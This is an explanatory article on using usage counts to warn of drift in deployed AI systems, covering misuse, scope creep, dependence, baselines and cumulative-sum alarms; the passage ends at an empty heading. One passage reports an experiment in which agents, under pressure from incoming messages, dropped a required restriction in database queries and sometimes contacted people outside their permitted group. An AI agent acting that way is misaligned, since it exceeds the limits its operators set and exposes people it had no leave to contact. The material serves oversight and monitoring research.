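# Usage counts as an early warning of drift in deployed AI systems

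## What is counted, and what deployment drift means

A usage count is a total of how much people or programs use a system over some period, such as queries in a day, tokens in a month or users in a quarter. It doesn't show what anyone asked for or received. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems routinely keep these totals to send bills and plan capacity. People have only more recently asked whether the totals can also warn of trouble. An organisation approves an AI system for some purpose, hands it to staff or customers, and from then on sees mostly numbers. Deployment drift is a change in how people use the system, away from what the organisation approved or expected.

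The drift can take the form of misuse, scope creep or dependence. Misuse is use that breaks the law or the provider's rules, as when someone has a writing assistant write two hundred fake hotel reviews. Scope creep is the spread of a system to purposes, users or data that nobody approved it for. For example, a town council adopts a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, and within a year the housing office is using it to draft eviction letters. Dependence is reliance so deep that, if the system went away, people or organisations would do worse than they did before they had it, rather than just miss the convenience. A bookkeeper depends on a model if she has let it reconcile her invoices for two years and now makes more mistakes by hand than she did before she had it.

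Identifying scope creep requires a written scope, which European law sometimes provides. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act treats an unplanned change to a system as a "substantial modification" if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. For systems that don't need such an assessment, the approved scope may be only what a manager had in mind.

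The creep can also start without a person. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps and tool calls, using permissions its user gave it earlier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes permissions that users granted for one purpose and that gradually extend to broader activities because nobody renews, narrows or withdraws them. Such slow failures rarely show in a single exchange, which is one reason to look at totals over time.

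### Drift in the model

Engineers mostly use "drift" to mean model drift or data drift rather than deployment drift. Model drift is a change in how the system behaves while people use it as before. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that recommends non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, then occasionally ignores that instruction after a quiet update by the provider, with no error in the logs. Data drift is a change in the inputs, so that the system receives material unlike what its makers tested it on.

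In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured model drift by having language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose pitches were identical but whose founders differed in name and university. One model was still on sale under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. An investment fund using that model would have been exposed to this drift without changing anything itself, and its count of calls would not have shown it.

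Deployment drift and data drift overlap. Once the housing office starts using the rubbish-collection chatbot, the inputs change too, and software that examines inputs might detect the change. A usage count doesn't record the inputs, so the operator has to infer the change from volume alone.

### The units

A query is one message or search that a user sends. An API call is one request that another program sends to the model through its application programming interface. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, about four characters of English. An active user is an account that used the system at least once in the period, and it is not always a person. A session is a stretch of use that the operator treats as one visit. An agent action is a step that has an effect outside the model's text, most often a tool call such as running a search, opening a file or sending an email.

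Some of these counts are less exact than they sound. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of coding agents, calculates total tokens by adding fresh input, text newly stored in a cache, text read back from the cache, and output. An operator who leaves out cached text will report a smaller number for the same work. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of 27 models at using tools, notes that token accounting differs across providers. It also counts tool calls separately from the turns in which a model generates text.

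Counts in different units diverge most when people move from chatbots to agents. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) models a typical agent session as three user messages, each answered with eight tool calls. Across 1,465 real tool calls, the results averaged 14,319 tokens each, or 2,909 when the software passed the model a shortened version. If the agent calls one tool at a time and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, the session takes 27 API calls, 24 to call the tools and three to write the answers. The model then processes about 940,000 tokens from the shortened tool results alone, more than nine tenths of which it has already read. The table compares this session with the same three messages sent to a plain chatbot.

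| Unit | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Queries | 3 | 3 |
| API calls to the model | 3 | 27 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 24 |
| Tokens of tool results processed | 0 | about 940,000 |

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, since superseded, on 500 software problems, four times each. Agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because they repeatedly feed the same context back into the model. On the same problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Two of the eight models used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A firm that switched supplier could therefore see its token count rise sharply while its staff did the same work.

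Redesigning an agent can change its token count even when the model and the task stay the same. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a robot agent had to pick up a can of alphabet soup and put it in a basket. It used 21 model calls and 1.09 million tokens when it worked through tool calls, and 8 calls and 219,000 tokens when it wrote code. Token counts are also easy to inflate deliberately.

### A written counting rule

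Most operators decide privately what counts as one use. Scholarly publishing is an exception, because libraries judge subscriptions partly by how much their readers use them and want publishers to count that use the same way. COUNTER Metrics, which maintains the common standard, built it on the assumption that a use meant a person requesting something. It made publishers exclude all bots, according to Research Information's *Measuring Usage in the Age of AI*. Then AI tools began to read articles on people's behalf. Silverchair, which supplies technology to publishers, reports in *Working Without a Rubric* that libraries saw their human usage fall while publishers saw raw usage spike.

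COUNTER Metrics' *Best Practice on Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (April 2026) put AI use in its own category, "Agent", so that it would be visible without overwhelming the figures for human use. An answer to a user's prompt counts as one response, however many queries the AI system ran to produce it, and the answer to a follow-up prompt in the same session counts as another. A new summary of an article also counts if it is made on request. Summaries that appear unrequested, stored summaries prepared in advance, and saved answers that a user reopens do not count.

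The unit for the articles themselves is the chunk, a passage of usually 100 to 300 words. The April rules count only chunks that the system used in its final answer, not those it looked at and dropped. If an answer draws on seven chunks of one article, the publisher records seven "total" uses and one "unique" use. The gap between the two counts predates these rules. Mellins-Cohen (2026), in *Metrics*, describes a website that automatically displays the full text to readers who only want the PDF. Each such reader generates two total uses and one unique use because of the page design, not the reader's interest.

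In October COUNTER added retrieval metrics, which the April rules had left out. These count every excerpt an AI system pulls during its initial search, whether or not the system uses it (Mellins-Cohen, *AI best practice phase two*, 2026). An assistant that pulled forty excerpts from an article and used seven would now add forty to one column, seven to another and one to a third. The update also extends the rules to outside AI tools, while COUNTER Metrics' *Best Practice on AI usage* (2026) still excludes malicious bots. The AI metrics began as an optional extension without formal audits, and a library sees them only if it asks.

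The April exclusion had a sensible motive. *Redefining how we measure scholarly impact* (Mellins-Cohen and Sisolak, 2026) argues that tracking every token and excerpt would overwhelm libraries with noise. But libraries want to know what they got for their money, while someone watching for drift may care a good deal about what an agent looked up and did not use. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were allowed to contact a defined set of people and received messages pressing them to go further. In all fifteen runs the agent made at least one database query that dropped a restriction it was supposed to respect, and in two it went on to contact people outside the permitted group. The exposure rate is therefore 13 per cent of runs if only actions are counted, but 100 per cent if queries are. Fifteen runs is a small sample. The experimenters also had to inspect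 the queries to identify the offending ones, so they could not have worked out either rate from the total number of queries.

### Who holds the counts

No single party sees all the usage data unless it develops the model, hosts it and runs the application. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. It can therefore count users, sessions, calls and tokens together. When the language-learning firm Duolingo builds a product on an OpenAI model, Duolingo knows its learners and what the product is for, while OpenAI receives a stream of calls from one customer. A developer is further removed from the usage data when its model runs on another company's cloud. Microsoft, for instance, hosts models by the French developer Mistral, and Microsoft receives and processes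 the usage data.

Hosts can total calls and tokens by customer or region. They could often look at content too, but their customers expect privacy.

The deploying organisation is closest to the work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers firms that run customer service on its platform a count of contacts involving AI agents and the share of AI-handled contacts that went on to human staff or other support. These figures reveal more about how a firm relies on the system than any token total, but they cover only the official system. Employees who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to a different one through a personal account, and the employer's count misses those. Publishers have the same problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *There's an elephant in the room but not in your usage reports* (2026) notes that the established metrics assume the reader is on the publisher's own platform.

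Regulators mostly see what the others report to them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments first ask hosts for the number of users and the total volume of model use, then for breakdowns by sector and location. Any such total will miss some use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Governments can still ask a cloud company that runs one of these models, but collecting the numbers at scale becomes very difficult when thousands of people run it on their own machines.

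### Why overseers want them, and how far practice has got

Despite these gaps, counts are attractive because billing systems already produce them at little extra cost, and they arrive within hours, whereas a survey takes months. They also reveal little about individuals. Stein and colleagues consider chat log analysis the most privacy-sensitive measure they discuss, and note that the other metrics are usually aggregates with little or no personal information. More detailed counts protect privacy less, since timestamps and a record of one agent's activities can be enough to identify its user.

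The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* describes the kind of case an overseer hopes to catch. A clinic sends a diagnostic model an unusual volume or mix of queries because staff are using a model made for children on elderly patients. The institute adds that a fault in how the clinic connected its software could produce the same signal. The count gives the overseer a reason to call the clinic, provided someone has established what volume is usual.

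Few operators have a tested method for any of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in spring 2025, with over 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring after release as "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly. The report records practitioners' views as of mid-2025 and does not test any monitoring method.

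Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Usage monitoring comes up mainly under human factors, where the gaps they list include the underuse of telemetry (the data a running system sends back automatically) and the difficulty of inferring users' intent from their usage. They place misuse under security, breaches of the terms of service under compliance, and data drift under functionality. They leave the measurement of adoption out of scope, although that is where a society-wide rise in reliance would first appear. The Australian government's *Statement 38*, a list of monitoring duties for its agencies, divides the work in a similar way. It assigns misuse to safety monitoring, which examines inputs and outputs, and includes "usage metrics" as a way to find friction points between staff and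 the system.

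## Three views of what usage counts can show

Few methods have been tested, so people disagree about how useful usage counts are. Some think a count makes a good alarm because it is easy to collect, protects users' privacy and is available immediately. Others think a count means little without knowing what the system was used for and how much it was used overall. Still others distrust any count that a company publishes about itself. These views overlap, and writers often give arguments for more than one.

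### Counts as an alarm

The first argument for counting is that people outside the AI companies can see little of how chatbots are used. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, points out that people use social media largely in public and chatbots in private. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules and TikTok seemed to play a part, journalists could raise the alarm and health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something as dangerous, the public would find out much less easily as long as only the company had the logs. Companies do let outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, but those tests don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

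Nicholas wants companies to publish summary statistics on how people use their systems in high-risk areas such as health care and education. He uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and argues that intuition is a poor guide to the likelihood. In early 2024 researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections. Shortly afterwards Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. The restriction may have kept people from false information or made it harder for them to learn about voting. Outsiders couldn't judge its effect because they didn't know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections or how they had been asking.

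Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, makes a similar argument about audits. A researcher can cheaply send a chatbot a list of prompts and work out what share of the answers are harmful. But the harm to society also depends on how many people send such prompts:

harmful answers = prompts sent × share of answers that are harmful

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to half of all questions about an obscure poison and to 1 per cent of questions about a common painkiller. If 200 people ask about the poison and 3 million about the painkiller, it gives 100 dangerous answers about the poison and 30,000 about the painkiller. An auditor who had only the percentages would mistakenly worry more about the poison. Marsh therefore proposes a public tool modelled on Google Trends, the free service that shows how interest in a search term changes over time.

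An organisation's own usage totals, which its billing system produces from the first day, may also be the only record of growth that nobody decided on. Suppose a town council's rubbish-collection chatbot answered 400 queries a week in its first spring and 1,500 a week a year later, though the town hadn't grown and the collection schedule hadn't changed. Nobody decided to use the chatbot for anything else, so the council's minutes don't record a change. A manager who sees the total at least has a reason to ask how people are using it.

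The manager doesn't need the alarm to be right most of the time. If a false alarm leads only to one phone call to the housing office, the council can tolerate many of them. That would be different if every alarm led to a suspended account or a formal investigation, so the case for a crude alarm depends on having a quick and harmless way to follow it up.

It also depends on which counts are meant. Nicholas and Marsh both ask for counts by subject, which require a person or a program to process what users typed. Google Trends works this way. According to *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note from OECD.AI, Google takes a sample of searches, removes what identifies the searchers, sorts the searches by topic and adds them up. Outsiders never see anyone's search, but Google's software has to process the searches in the sample. The council's total is produced without such processing, so it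 doesn't reveal the eviction letters. Much of the published case for usage data therefore supports counts that are more detailed, and more intrusive to produce, than the totals billing systems already generate.

### Totals without content or a denominator

Harmful use may be far too rare to noticeably affect a total. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. Suppose that one message in 100,000, or 26,000 a day, helped someone commit fraud. If the fraud doubled overnight, total traffic would rise by 0.001 per cent. An ordinary dip of 1 per cent on a public holiday would be 26 million messages, a thousand times as many, so anyone who watched only the total would miss the increase in fraud.

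A change of purpose can be just as hard to see. Suppose instead that residents send the council's chatbot 600 questions a week about rubbish. A year later they know the collection days and send only 450, while the housing office sends 150 requests for eviction letters. The total is still 600, but its composition, meaning how it divides among purposes, has changed, and a quarter of the use is now for a purpose nobody approved.

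Even a count of one kind of use is hard to interpret without a denominator, the total that turns it into a rate. If fraudulent messages and total messages both double, fraud's share of use stays the same. That is reassuring to someone checking whether the system is drifting towards fraud, but the police still have twice as many fraudulent messages to deal with.

Google Trends has a different problem because its index is based on a term's share of all searches, which can fall while the number of searches for the term rises. According to *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026), the service publishes no volumes, only an index from 0 to 100. It compares searches for a term with all other searches in the same place and period, and sets the term's highest point in the chosen period to 100. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 searches in January are for a certain drug, and this is the peak. If 3,000 of 200,000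 searches in June are for the drug, its share has fallen from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent and the index drops from 100 to 75, although 50 per cent more people are searching for it (if each searches once).

An AI tool that followed this pattern exactly would leave out the number of prompts, which Marsh's own argument about audits requires. It would also fail to show a general rise in reliance on AI. If people doubled their use of chatbots for every subject, every line on the chart would stay where it was. An overseer therefore needs both the count and the denominator, because either a share or a total can hide changes when reported alone.

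#### Whether misuse stands out in compute

The amount of computing power a customer uses might be a better signal than the number of messages, at least for serious misuse. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why that might work and why they doubt it.

Goemans and colleagues mainly discuss what they call non-model gains, improvements in an AI system's abilities that don't come from a better underlying model. One source is using more computing power when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Another is the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security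 flaw. Users may also have assets that the developer lacks, such as classified data. Because other people add these things after release, a developer can't discover every danger by testing the model beforehand. Goemans and colleagues conclude that governance has to extend to the organisations that build on models and the cloud companies that run them.

If models perform better with more computing, dangerous work may use enough of it for a cloud company to notice without reading any content. That would be especially useful when customers rent hardware and run models themselves, because inspecting content there might require technical advances in secure computing. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring computing use could in principle catch tasks that are both prone to misuse and much improved by heavy computing, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. But they are unsure whether such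 misuse takes enough computing to stand out to a cloud company, or whether it will continue to. The token counts in the previous section give some support to that doubt, because if an ordinary coding agent uses over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, a criminal's agent would be one of many heavy users.

Goemans and colleagues see more promise in combining signals. If a content-screening program flags something dangerous and the customer's computing use also spikes, the company might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the customer is verified and the activity fits its known business.

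A second signal can make a drift detector's alarms much more reliable. Suppose criminals use 100 of a cloud company's million accounts. A detector that looks for spikes in usage catches 80 of them, but it also flags 1 per cent of the innocent accounts, which is 9,999, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are correct. If the company adds a content screen that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both detectors will flag 64 of the criminal accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so roughly two in five of the joint alarms will be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the mistakes wouldn't be independent. For example, a legitimate security researcher would probably set off both detectors.

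The same paper supports sharing usage statistics in ways that protect privacy, because knowing how AI is spreading helps governments decide how to prepare society for it. The doubts it raises are about catching an individual wrongdoer from patterns of computing. Totals may work quite well for tracking the spread of AI through an economy, where common uses matter more than rare ones.

#### What the sceptics assume

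The argument from rarity depends on the overseer looking at one enormous total. Harmful messages too few to notice among 2.6 billion could be nearly everything one account sends. If that account goes from 40 calls a day to 40,000, the change is obvious in its own count, as it is when a department takes up a new purpose. But there are many more of these smaller totals to watch, so a company that monitors a million accounts will see thousands of innocent spikes, as in the example above.

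The content of chats often wouldn't settle the matter, though sceptics also tend to assume it would. Nicholas imagines someone who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The chat log would look the same whether the user was running a scam or just found it awkward to ask an associate for money. Sorting chats by topic has a similar limit. If someone fell seriously ill after taking a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials might ask the company how many people consult it about that disease. The company might be unable to separate people diagnosing themselves from those who were curious, or who had read the news and wanted to test the chatbot.

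But content does narrow the possibilities. When Microsoft gave Marsh counts of prompts containing certain words about German elections, he still couldn't see what people were asking.

### Counts that companies publish about themselves

AI companies release only the data they want others to see, according to researchers quoted in Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, says nobody has an independent source to check the companies' reports against. Shayne Longpre, a recent doctoral graduate of the MIT Media Lab, says no single company's report gives the whole picture.

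This objection applies even to honest companies. A company decides what counts as a use, which uses to report and when to report them, and those choices can give a flattering impression. Suppose a company reports a rising number of users one year. The next year that number stops growing while its agents use more tokens every month, and the company reports tokens instead. Both figures are accurate, and readers see two rising numbers.

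Marsh makes a milder version of this complaint. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular data on how people use their products, but says the companies still control how that use is presented. Their publications focus on AI at work and its possible effects on the economy, so they are less useful to people who study elections or health. Marsh also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has acknowledged that in company safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei wants companies to bring in outside evaluators.

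Inviting outside researchers only partly solves the problem. OpenAI worked with researchers from Harvard and Duke on its large study of ChatGPT use. Marsh calls such partnerships "independence by permission", a phrase from research on social media. The researchers may be scrupulous, but the company chose to give them access and could refuse it next time.

A more political criticism is that publishing figures can replace accountability. Nicholas cites scholars, including David Widder and colleagues, who argue that transparency efforts can be co-opted for political ends. Other critics he cites warn that disclosure can draw attention away from the worst problems, or leave oversight to watchdog groups with little money. A dashboard of usage statistics could have both effects.

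Nicholas replies that usage information is better placed than most disclosures, because lawmakers are writing AI rules, researchers in the field have funding, and the purpose is clear. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody could act on the figures, but it answers Widder's charge less well, because lawmakers who are eager for evidence will use whatever the companies select. Nicholas himself warns that transparency reports can become marketing when companies control what goes into them, and he judged that Microsoft's 2024 AI report consisted largely of marketing language and statistics without context.

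#### What outsiders can collect

Researchers can ask users for data directly instead of relying on the companies. Reuel and Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which pools 85,633 exchanges between users and chatbots from seven earlier datasets, all collected with consent. That is about as many messages as ChatGPT received in three seconds in July 2025. For Rutgers University's much larger *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year, and the researchers analysed 3.4 million of those conversations.

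For common uses, the main difficulty is that these people volunteered, and volunteers may differ from other users. A random sample of the same size, 85,000 exchanges, would give good estimates of how many people ask about health or homework. Self-selection is the biggest problem for measuring misuse, since someone planning a fraud has good reason not to share the conversation with a university. Researchers can use outside data of this kind to check what a company reports about ordinary use, but they still need the company's own records to study abuse.

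People who distrust self-published counts therefore need access to those records, by permission or by law. But they may be too strict if they treat a count they can't check this way as no evidence at all. A figure that hurts the company publishing it, such as a fall in users, is more believable for that reason. Many useful counts are also never published. A hospital that counts its own staff's queries to find out whether a system has spread to new wards has no one to impress, though that may change if a department head expects next year's budget to depend on the figure.

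### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether an overseer can find a usable baseline, a normal level with which to compare the count. There is no history to compare with on the first day, and by the time one has built up, the product and its users may have changed. Usage also varies with the time of year. Rutgers University found that schoolwork's share of conversations climbs in late August, dips at Thanksgiving and falls by half over the winter break. An operator who didn't know the school calendar would raise an alarm every autumn, while one who did might notice something odd, such as a homework tool that stays busy through the holidays. Counts become much more useful as alarms if operators can build baselines like that for their own systems, but if growth and seasonal changes outweigh everything else, even a small account's total will be hard to interpret.

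Even a good baseline can't reveal drift that doesn't change the total usage count, and different kinds of drift affect the total differently. Misuse by a few people is too small to notice in a company-wide total but may show up in the counts for their own accounts. Scope creep raises the total when the new purpose adds to the old one, but may not change it when the new purpose replaces the old one.

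Dependence may be the hardest to detect. If the bookkeeper from the previous section gives her model 300 invoices every month, her usage stays flat even as her own skill declines. A colleague who doubled his use last month might give the model up tomorrow without trouble. To find out which of them depends on the model, their employer would have to see how each works without it.

The count must also stay accurate once it can trigger an alarm, because people then have a reason to distort it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly active users have to share certain data with researchers. A company near that line has a reason to use a narrower definition of a user when it reports to the regulator than when it reports to investors. Users can adapt too. If a provider reviews every account that makes more than 10,000 calls a day, someone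 who wants 45,000 can make 9,000 from each of five accounts. An outside auditor with full access to the records could check how the company counts its users, but would still see five accounts below the limit unless something else connected them.

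## What to compare a count against

An operator can judge whether 1,500 chatbot queries a week is high or low only by comparing it with an expected number. That baseline can come from the system's own past, similar systems elsewhere, the forecast in the approval papers, a workload the organisation already counts, or a fixed number in a rule. Each of these fails in some circumstances.

### The system's own past

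Most operators start by comparing a count with last week's or last month's, because they already have those figures. That works for a mature system with steady use, but few AI systems are like that.

Seasonal variation is the easiest difficulty to handle, given enough years of data. Flu returns every winter, so an ordinary January would look like an epidemic if compared with July. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) handles this with a standard method called Serfling regression, which fits a curve to past years to estimate what share of patients would have flu-like symptoms each week if there were no epidemic. The epidemic starts at the first of several consecutive weeks that are more than 1.96 standard deviations above the curve, where the standard deviation measures how far a typical week strays from the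 expected value. A homework chatbot needs a similar curve that accounts for school holidays. But the flu study had ten seasons of data, while a product on sale for fourteen months has been through one full autumn, or two at most, and its operator can't yet separate the start of term from ordinary growth.

To allow for growth, the operator can compare each week's count with the average of the previous four weeks. This baseline rises with use, but it also rises with drift. Suppose a housing office sends the council's rubbish-collection chatbot five more requests each week than the week before. The weekly count will never be more than 12.5 above the four-week average. After a year the office is sending 260 requests a week, and the alarm has never gone off.

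Product launches cause sudden jumps in usage counts. For example, use might triple when a supplier adds its chatbot to an office email program. The operator could start a new baseline, but would then have only a few days of history and would treat any change that began with the launch as normal. A launch is a bad time to stop looking for drift, because new features are one reason people find new purposes for a system.

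### Similar systems elsewhere

From the first day, a council can compare its count with that of a neighbouring council that has the same chatbot. Both have the same seasons and supplier, so if use jumps in both towns in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause.

Usage counts can differ widely between healthy systems. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (June 2026) compares countries by dividing the number of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by each country's population. Across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, the average rose from about 18 per cent in January 2025 to 28 per cent a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 per cent. An alarm set at twice the peer average would go off in Singapore every month, although high use there is not evidence of wrongdoing. The measure also leaves out use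 through APIs and through chatbots built into other products, so two countries or two firms could look different only because one mainly uses AI through its own software.

Comparing a deployment's count with its peers' counts also fails to reveal drift when they all drift together. If housing officers from ten councils learn at the same conference that the chatbot can write eviction letters, each council's count will look normal next to the other nine.

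### The forecast and the workload

Approval papers often contain a forecast, because somebody had to budget for the system. This is the only baseline directly linked to what the organisation approved, and the reasoning behind it can be more useful than the number. Say the council has 8,000 households and expected each to ask two or three questions a year about bins, which makes about 400 queries a week. If the chatbot now answers 1,500 a week, each household would have to be asking almost ten questions a year about bins, which is hard to believe.

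People forecast usage when they know least about the system. A manager who wants approval may choose a low figure to keep the cost down or a high one to make the benefits look larger. A good tool can also exceed its forecast simply because residents like it. If the forecast is too high, drift can go unnoticed, because the housing office's requests can add to the total without taking it above the forecast.

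An operator can divide usage by workload to avoid having to model some growth and seasonal changes. If a hospital's scans and its queries to an image-reading system both rise by 20 per cent in a month, there is little to explain, because the number of scans already reflects the hospital's growth and its winter rush.

The ratio becomes misleading when AI changes the workload. If a firm halves its complaints staff because a chatbot now handles the easy cases, queries per employee will double even if total use stays the same. A law office may take on more clients because drafting has become quicker, and queries per client may then stay level while the office comes to rely on the tool for far more work. Switching from chat to agents also distorts the ratio, because one employee's three messages can turn into 27 API calls. Workload is probably the best of these baselines for a system with one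 narrow job, but a general assistant that staff use for everything has no natural workload to divide by.

### The EU's 45 million users

A count can be compared against a fixed threshold without any history, peers or forecast. The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Providers above it must share data with researchers and meet other duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, search engines must publish their average number of "active recipients" at least once every six months.

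OpenAI publishes this count for ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Land reported that it rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. OpenAI published the next count on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. It was 120.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold.

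Passing the threshold did not automatically bring the extra duties into force. A European Commission spokesman said large language models might fall under the Act but that officials had to decide "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. They were still deciding in April 2026, when the count reached about 159 million, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, more than ten months after the first count above the threshold. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the duties do not yet apply in early December. By January 2027 OpenAI must, among other things, assess and reduce risks to children, users' mental well-being and elections. The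 latest count on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, over four times the threshold.

This count would be a poor early warning. It appears twice a year and averages six months, so it lags behind a service that is growing quickly. It also covers only search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, because the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. If OpenAI made the chatbot search more often, the count could rise without any change in what people asked.

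Once a service has passed the threshold, comparing its count with the threshold doesn't show further growth. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that the Commission designated Roblox, with 46.6 million users, and Reddit, with 57.2 million, on the same day as ChatGPT search. ChatGPT search has added 65 million users since its first count above the threshold, more than either of those services has in total, without crossing another threshold. Outsiders may learn even less about a service below the threshold. Anthropic described its own count for the six months to October 2025 only as "well below" 45 million, which doesn't show whether it was rising or falling.

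The rule is still a reasonable way to give the largest services more duties, as lawmakers wanted. A threshold known in advance is fair and easy to apply, although companies may try to stay under it. But because the rule is based on a service's size, it doesn't measure the changes in usage that someone watching for drift needs to track.

### Finding a small, lasting rise

Inside an organisation, operators can set a threshold based on how much use normally varies. For example, a service might average 1,000 queries a day with a standard deviation of 158, so that about two days in three fall between 842 and 1,158. Staff then find a new purpose for it, which adds 50 queries a day.

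A common alarm fires when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above average, which here means above 1,474. If daily counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), chance alone will set it off about once in two years. The drift raises the average only to 1,050, so the alarm would take about nine months to fire, which is too slow for practical use.

The weakness of this alarm is that it looks at each day separately. A single day of 1,050 queries means nothing, but a month of such days means a good deal. A cumulative sum adds up the small excesses:

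S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 1,000 − 25)

Here x(t) is the number of queries on day t, and S(t) is the running total at the end of that day. Each day the operator adds the day's queries to yesterday's total and subtracts 1,025. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The alarm fires when the total reaches 790, which is five standard deviations. Five days might look like this:

| Day | Queries | Queries minus 1,025 | Running total |
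|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | +75 | 75 |
| 2 | 980 | −45 | 30 |
| 3 | 900 | −125 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,250 | +225 | 225 |
| 5 | 1,060 | +35 | 260 |

The extra 25 is half the drift the operator wants to find. An average day lowers the total by 25 without drift and raises it by 25 with drift of that size. At that pace the total would take 32 days to reach 790, but it can't go below zero, which limits how much a run of quiet days can lower it. The alarm therefore fires sooner, on average about 22 days after the drift begins.

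The drawback is a false alarm about every 82 days. The operator can make false alarms rarer by raising the alarm level. At 1,580, twice the original level, they occur about every 590 days, but the alarm takes about 51 days to detect the drift.

These figures assume that daily counts are independent and roughly normally distributed, but real counts are neither. Weekends are quiet, and a deadline can keep a whole office busy for a week. Several busy days in a row push the total up quickly, so an operator who ignored such patterns would get more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

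Growth is a bigger problem. It is not unusual for use of an AI product to double in a year, which takes growth of about 0.2 per cent a day. At that rate, the daily count rises by 50 queries within 25 days, as much as it rose from the drift. The running total would reach 790 on about day 40 even if nobody used the service for anything new and every day's count followed the trend exactly.

The operator can subtract the expected growth too, but she must know the rate precisely. If she assumes 0.1 per cent a day and the true rate is 0.2 per cent, the actual count will exceed the expected count by 50 queries a day after about seven weeks. The cumulative sum is good at detecting small changes, but it can't distinguish them from a small error in the baseline.

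### How many alarms are real

Even with a sound baseline, false alarms will outnumber real ones if drift is rare, as they did for the cloud company looking for criminal accounts. Suppose a company watches 200 internal AI services for 50 weeks, giving it 10,000 weekly counts. Drift affects 1 per cent of these counts, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of those and fires falsely on 5 per cent of the rest.

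- Weeks with drift: 100, of which the alarm catches 80.
- Weeks without drift: 9,900, of which the alarm wrongly flags 495.
- Share of alarms that are real: 80 ÷ (80 + 495) = about 14 per cent.

The company investigates about seven alarms for each real case, which is manageable if each takes only a phone call. The cumulative sum above is also less accurate than this imaginary alarm, at least in ordinary weeks, because it raises a false alarm every 82 days, or in 8 to 9 per cent of weeks.

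The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common drift is. If drift were present in one week in ten, 64 per cent of alarms would be real, but if it were present in one week in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent would be. A new operator doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth and can't work it out from the usage counts. She can find out only by investigating the alarms, along with some of the weeks without alarms, and recording what she finds.

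### Google Flu Trends

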